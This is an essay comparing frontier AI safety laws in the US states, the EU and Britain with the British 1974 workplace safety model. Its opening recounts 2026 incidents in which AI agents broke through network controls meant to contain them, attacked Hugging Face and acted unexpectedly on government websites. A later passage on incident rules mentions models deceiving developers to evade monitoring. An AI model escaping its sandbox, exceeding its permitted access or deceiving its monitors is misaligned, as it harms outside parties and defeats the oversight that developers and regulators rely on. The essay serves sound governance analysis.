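OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of goodwill than its warnings, because they delayed its own work. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided separately when each type of work could restart. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs.

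The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to 北京商报. OpenAI stopped the run, and later paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

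This is how the committee expected a responsible employer to behave when someone found a real problem. The pauses are also evidence that developers can stop despite competition. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause partly because its rivals had made no such promise, yet OpenAI paused seven months later without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Anthropic also suspended some non-essential training after its own incidents.

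But OpenAI's pauses were short, and the September one did not affect ChatGPT, so the company could keep serving its customers. The pauses also followed embarrassing accidents. Condon reports that OpenAI announced the September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, at a time when lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down. This timing makes it hard to separate goodwill from public pressure.

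OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. It expects to pause again as problems emerge. A harder test of goodwill would be a six-month pause when there had been no accident and a rival was about to release a better model.

### Employees as safety representatives

Safety representatives in British workplaces can put pressure on their employers from inside, partly because they know the work. AI researchers know far more about their employers' models than most officials do, and they are hard to replace, which gives managers a reason to listen to them.

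Thomas mentions a recent series of high-profile resignations over safety at frontier developers. A resignation can draw public attention to a problem, but it leaves the company with one fewer person likely to object, and the person who left can no longer see what the company is doing.

Employees who stay also take a risk if they speak to outsiders. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, and they denied mishandling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI called their conduct a "significant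 breach of trust" and denied firing them for raising concerns.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Dent (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that the researchers also warned their dismissal might discourage other employees. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because their colleagues may not be sure what they can safely discuss with outside experts.

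California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. This is valuable, but it mainly helps employees who have already found a danger. British safety representatives have clearer legal rights, including the right to look for dangers.

AI employees may have mixed motives as well. Many own shares in their company, so a delay that makes a model safer can cost them money, just as a slower machine reduces the pay of workers on piece rates.

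The main difference is that employees of AI companies are not the people most at risk. A miner who inspects a mine has a personal reason to find the gas, because he works there. The committee's belief that employers and workers shared an interest rested on the fact that workers were the ones who got hurt. A researcher at an AI company would suffer in a global catastrophe, but is no more likely than anyone else to be the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack. The staff of Hugging Face had at least as much at stake in OpenAI's hacking tests as OpenAI's own employees did, but had no right to inspect the tests.

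## Frontier AI laws compared with the 1974 Act

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI safety since 2025, and the European Union has begun to enforce its own. All of these laws make developers responsible for finding and controlling their own risks, as the 1974 Act does for employers, but they use different parts of the British design.

California's governor signed the first of the state laws, SB 53, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Legislature) uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed a third law in July 2026, the first to require yearly independent audits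 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state laws address catastrophes, which they define as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of harms.

| Part of the British design | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | None | None | None | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
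| Written policy | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a detailed framework | Publish and follow a framework from 2028, with a yearly audit | Framework under the code of practice |
| Codes | No official code | No official code | No official code | Official code, with other methods allowed |
| Worker voice | Protection for safety staff who report dangers | None in the Act | Protection for safety staff who report dangers | Separate law on whistleblowers |
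| Inspectors with power to stop work | None | None | None, but private auditors | Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| Licensing for the worst hazards | None | Registration only | Registration only | Notification only |

### A written policy without a general duty

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, such as the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the precautions that follow, the use of outside assessors and protection against theft. The state can fine a developer that does not publish a compliant framework, breaks its own framework, misleads people about it or fails to report a serious incident, but it cannot fine a developer for weak precautions alone.

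Suppose a framework commits a company to testing each model for its ability to help make biological weapons, after which the chief executive decides whether the benefits of release outweigh the risk. If a test finds a serious danger, the chief executive approves the release anyway, and the company publishes an honest summary, it has apparently complied with SB 53. Under a duty like the British one, the company would have to prove that no further precaution was reasonably practicable.

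A few provisions come close to requiring adequate precautions. The law defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document without any precautions would probably not count. The developer must also describe how it reviews, before deploying a model, whether its precautions are adequate, though it chooses the standard. The only general standard of care is an unenforceable statement in the opening findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

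New York's law is slightly stricter because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects. It also sets up an office that can make rules, but the law's examples of such rules are all about reporting and publication, so the office probably could not use this power to set a safety standard.

The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a bigger addition. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer, and can see unredacted documents. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. This will make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. But the auditor does not have to assess whether the framework is adequate, so a company that follows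 weak rules could still receive a clean report.

The state laws copy the 1974 Act's written policy but not its general duty. The Robens committee proposed the written policy as one of its "small pressures", to work alongside a broad duty on employers. Without that duty, a developer has a reason to promise less, since it risks a fine for breaking a strict framework but not for writing a lax one. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Even if Anthropic's promise to pause had been in its statutory framework, the company could have dropped it by following this procedure.

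New York's legislature originally went further. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) summarises the first version, signed in December 2025, as prohibiting deployments that pose risks of critical harm. The governor had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text omits the prohibition. It also cuts the maximum fines by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

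*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the toughest state bills have failed while those that mirror industry practice have become law. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Lawmakers added compulsory outside assessment to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. The Illinois legislature, however, passed an audit requirement by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

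Publication is still useful. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported enough, so the law spreads the better companies' practice, as the committee wanted legislation to do. Critics can also quote a published framework when a company departs from it. All three laws leave other legal duties in place, so a developer can still face a negligence claim, but normally only after someone has been harmed, whereas the British general duty lets inspectors act before then.

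### How the European rules differ

The EU's AI Act does contain a general duty. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The duty concerns the risk itself, so a company could follow its framework fully and still break the law. However, Article 55 does not say how far the company must reduce the risk, while the British duty at least has the test of gross disproportion.

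Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commit to ensuring that systemic risks are "acceptable". They set the criteria for what is acceptable and justify them. Before putting a model on the market, they identify and analyse its risks and compare them with the criteria. If the risks are not acceptable, they add precautions and repeat the assessment.

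Signatories must also review the framework at least once a year after releasing a model. They must assess whether they have followed it and, separately, whether it is appropriate for the risks, including those they expect over the next 12 months. A near miss can trigger an earlier review. An Illinois auditor must check the company's compliance with the law and its internal controls, but does not have to assess whether its framework is appropriate for the risks.

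Each company decides what counts as acceptable, which is the obvious weakness. But the company must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it, so officials can at least see the criteria and challenge them.

In law, the code works much like a British approved code of practice. A company need not follow it, but one that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". A British employer has to do this only if a case reaches court, while a European developer has to satisfy the Commission. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The code often expects companies to adopt at least the state of the art, which is more than British good practice demands, since HSE does not require a precaution just because a few leading firms have taken it.

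The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under *Article 93* (European Commission), it may request that a company take steps to comply with the law, or take extra precautions if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are the nearest equivalent to improvement and prohibition notices. If the company offers commitments of its own, the Commission can make them binding, which is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation.

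The Commission may have much less power over what happens inside a laboratory. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened in training or tests. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that some lawyers think the exclusion puts such testing outside the law. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can act against a product on the market but, unlike a factory inspector, cannot examine how it is made. The Commission could reply that Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

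### Fines, incident reports and employees

None of the three state laws gives an official the power to stop a training run or a release. In California, only the attorney general can seek a fine for breaking a framework, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold. It would not change the decision in the earlier example of two competing developers, where releasing early was worth at least £200 million.

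British and European fines are much heavier. The English sentencing guideline sets a starting point of £4 million for the worst safety offences by large firms. The Next Web's August 2026 report on the EU's new powers puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers only matters such as the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that the EU requires companies to notify the Commission about their most advanced models. Companies do not need the Commission's permission to release them.

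Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and might not have qualified. The states will therefore receive no reports of many near misses from which a regulator could learn. British law before 1974 had a similar gap, which is why the Aberfan slide was not a notifiable accident.

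California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks when they report a danger to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response. In California, an employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. California therefore shifts the burden of proof to developers in retaliation cases, but not on whether their precautions are adequate.

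The protection covers reports to officials, managers and certain colleagues, but not to outside safety organisations, so it would be of limited help to someone in the position of the three researchers OpenAI fired. New York's Act has no such protection. No state gives employees the right British safety representatives have to inspect the work and to be consulted before it changes.

### Proposals before Congress

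The United States has no federal law of this kind, but according to CSIS, an executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine models before release. That month the government also used export controls to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Mythos could find software vulnerabilities on a large scale. So the government can already use a power designed for trade to keep many people away from a dangerous model.

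*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could still block a model, much as a British inspector can prohibit dangerous work without finding a breach of the law. But developers would have less guidance on how to avoid being blocked.
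- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This is licensing, which the committee accepted for a few very hazardous activities. With so few companies, staffing should be manageable, but it is hard to say what a model must show to be safe enough.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm outsiders, the people whom section 3 of the 1974 Act protects in Britain. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

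Of the three, only the SAFE AI draft would put officials where models are trained. Approval before release would not have prevented the 2026 incidents in which models escaped from tests. But 18 months is a long time in this industry, and OpenAI went from its first "High" cybersecurity rating to a possible "Critical" one in about six months.

### Inspecting a handful of companies

The Robens committee rejected constant inspection because there were hundreds of thousands of workplaces, about 290 for each authorised factory inspector. Constant supervision of frontier AI would take far fewer people. If ten developers were large enough to need it and a government stationed ten evaluators at each, it would employ 100 people, about a tenth as many as the inspectors the committee had to plan with. The developers could pay for the evaluators, as New York and Illinois already charge developers for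 the administration of their AI laws.

Evaluators who work at a company every day could read monitoring logs and talk to researchers before a decision is final. Someone in that position at Pike River might have acted on the methane records.

One good objection is that evaluators who spend years inside one company may come to share its views, as some magistrates came to share those of the mill owners after 1802. Another is that governments would have to compete with the developers for the same few specialists. The committee would probably also have worried that researchers would leave safety to the evaluators, though it had no good evidence that outside supervision has this effect. A government could reduce the first problem by moving evaluators between companies. The shortage of specialists is harder to solve, but it is a reason to start training them early rather than rely on the companies.

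Evaluators also need the authority to act on what their access shows them. An evaluator who sees a dangerous training run but can only write a report has less power than a British inspector in a print shop, who can order dangerous work to stop.

### Britain

Britain pioneered goal-setting safety law but has been slow to apply anything like it to frontier AI developers. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. Two years later, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* was still urging the party to keep that promise. The government has regulated AI where people use it, through each sector's regulator. Its AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities but cannot compel a company to cooperate or to fix problems the institute finds.

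Ritchie wants a regulator to enforce commitments that most frontier developers have already made voluntarily, including testing before release. One practical argument for this is that a business using an AI system, such as a print shop, can decide where to use it but cannot retrain it. If a model is too easy to misuse, the law can require its developer to fix it once, instead of requiring thousands of businesses to guard against the fault.

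Some people worry that developers would tell the institute less if a regulator could use the information against them. Ritchie would keep the institute and the regulator separate and limit what they share. The Robens committee considered separating advice from enforcement in factories in a similar way, but decided that they belonged together. Its reasoning is less persuasive for AI, because the institute depends on companies volunteering access. If the law compelled access, there would be less need for two bodies.

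HSE thinks the 1974 Act already applies to AI at work, because goal-setting law does not depend on the technology. Employers must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety, including cybersecurity threats, and control the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also regulates AI in the design and supply of workplace machinery. If the print shop bought a press that used AI to decide when its guard could open, the owner would have to assess that risk, and the manufacturer would have duties too.

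This shows an advantage of general duties, since Parliament did not have to foresee AI in 1974 for the law to cover it. But HSE's claim is mainly about workplaces. As worded, section 3 might also apply to a developer in Britain whose work endangered the public's health or safety. HSE does not claim this, and many leading developers train their models abroad.

### Flexible duties or fixed rules

The best argument for flexible duties is that nobody yet knows which precautions work best, so a fixed rule could keep companies using a poor method. The EU code acknowledges this uncertainty and says that companies which achieve equal or better safety more efficiently deserve consideration as examples for others.

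Fixed thresholds can also go out of date. A developer that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations would fall outside all three state laws. California's legislature expected such problems and told a state department to review the definitions every year. The EU is more flexible because it can designate smaller models individually if they pose a systemic risk.

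On the other hand, a flexible duty works only if people interpret it well. The rule that Grenfell Tower's walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire" was correct, but it did not protect the residents. A company can argue for months about whether a risk is acceptable, but not about whether it filed a report within 72 hours. Fixed rules are also better at countering the competitive pressure to shorten testing. If every developer must test for two more months, each knows that its rivals will do the same, whereas a duty to test "adequately" gives each a reason to hope that a shorter test will do.

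The American state laws combine the two approaches oddly, setting precise rules for documents and deadlines but leaving safety itself to the developer. A better law would start with a duty to reduce catastrophic risks so far as is reasonably practicable, during training as well as after release. Because the probabilities are so uncertain, the developer would have to prove that it had met this duty. Legislators could then add fixed rules for the few precautions that are easy to describe and check, and give evaluators the power to stop work when a developer breaches the duty or a rule.
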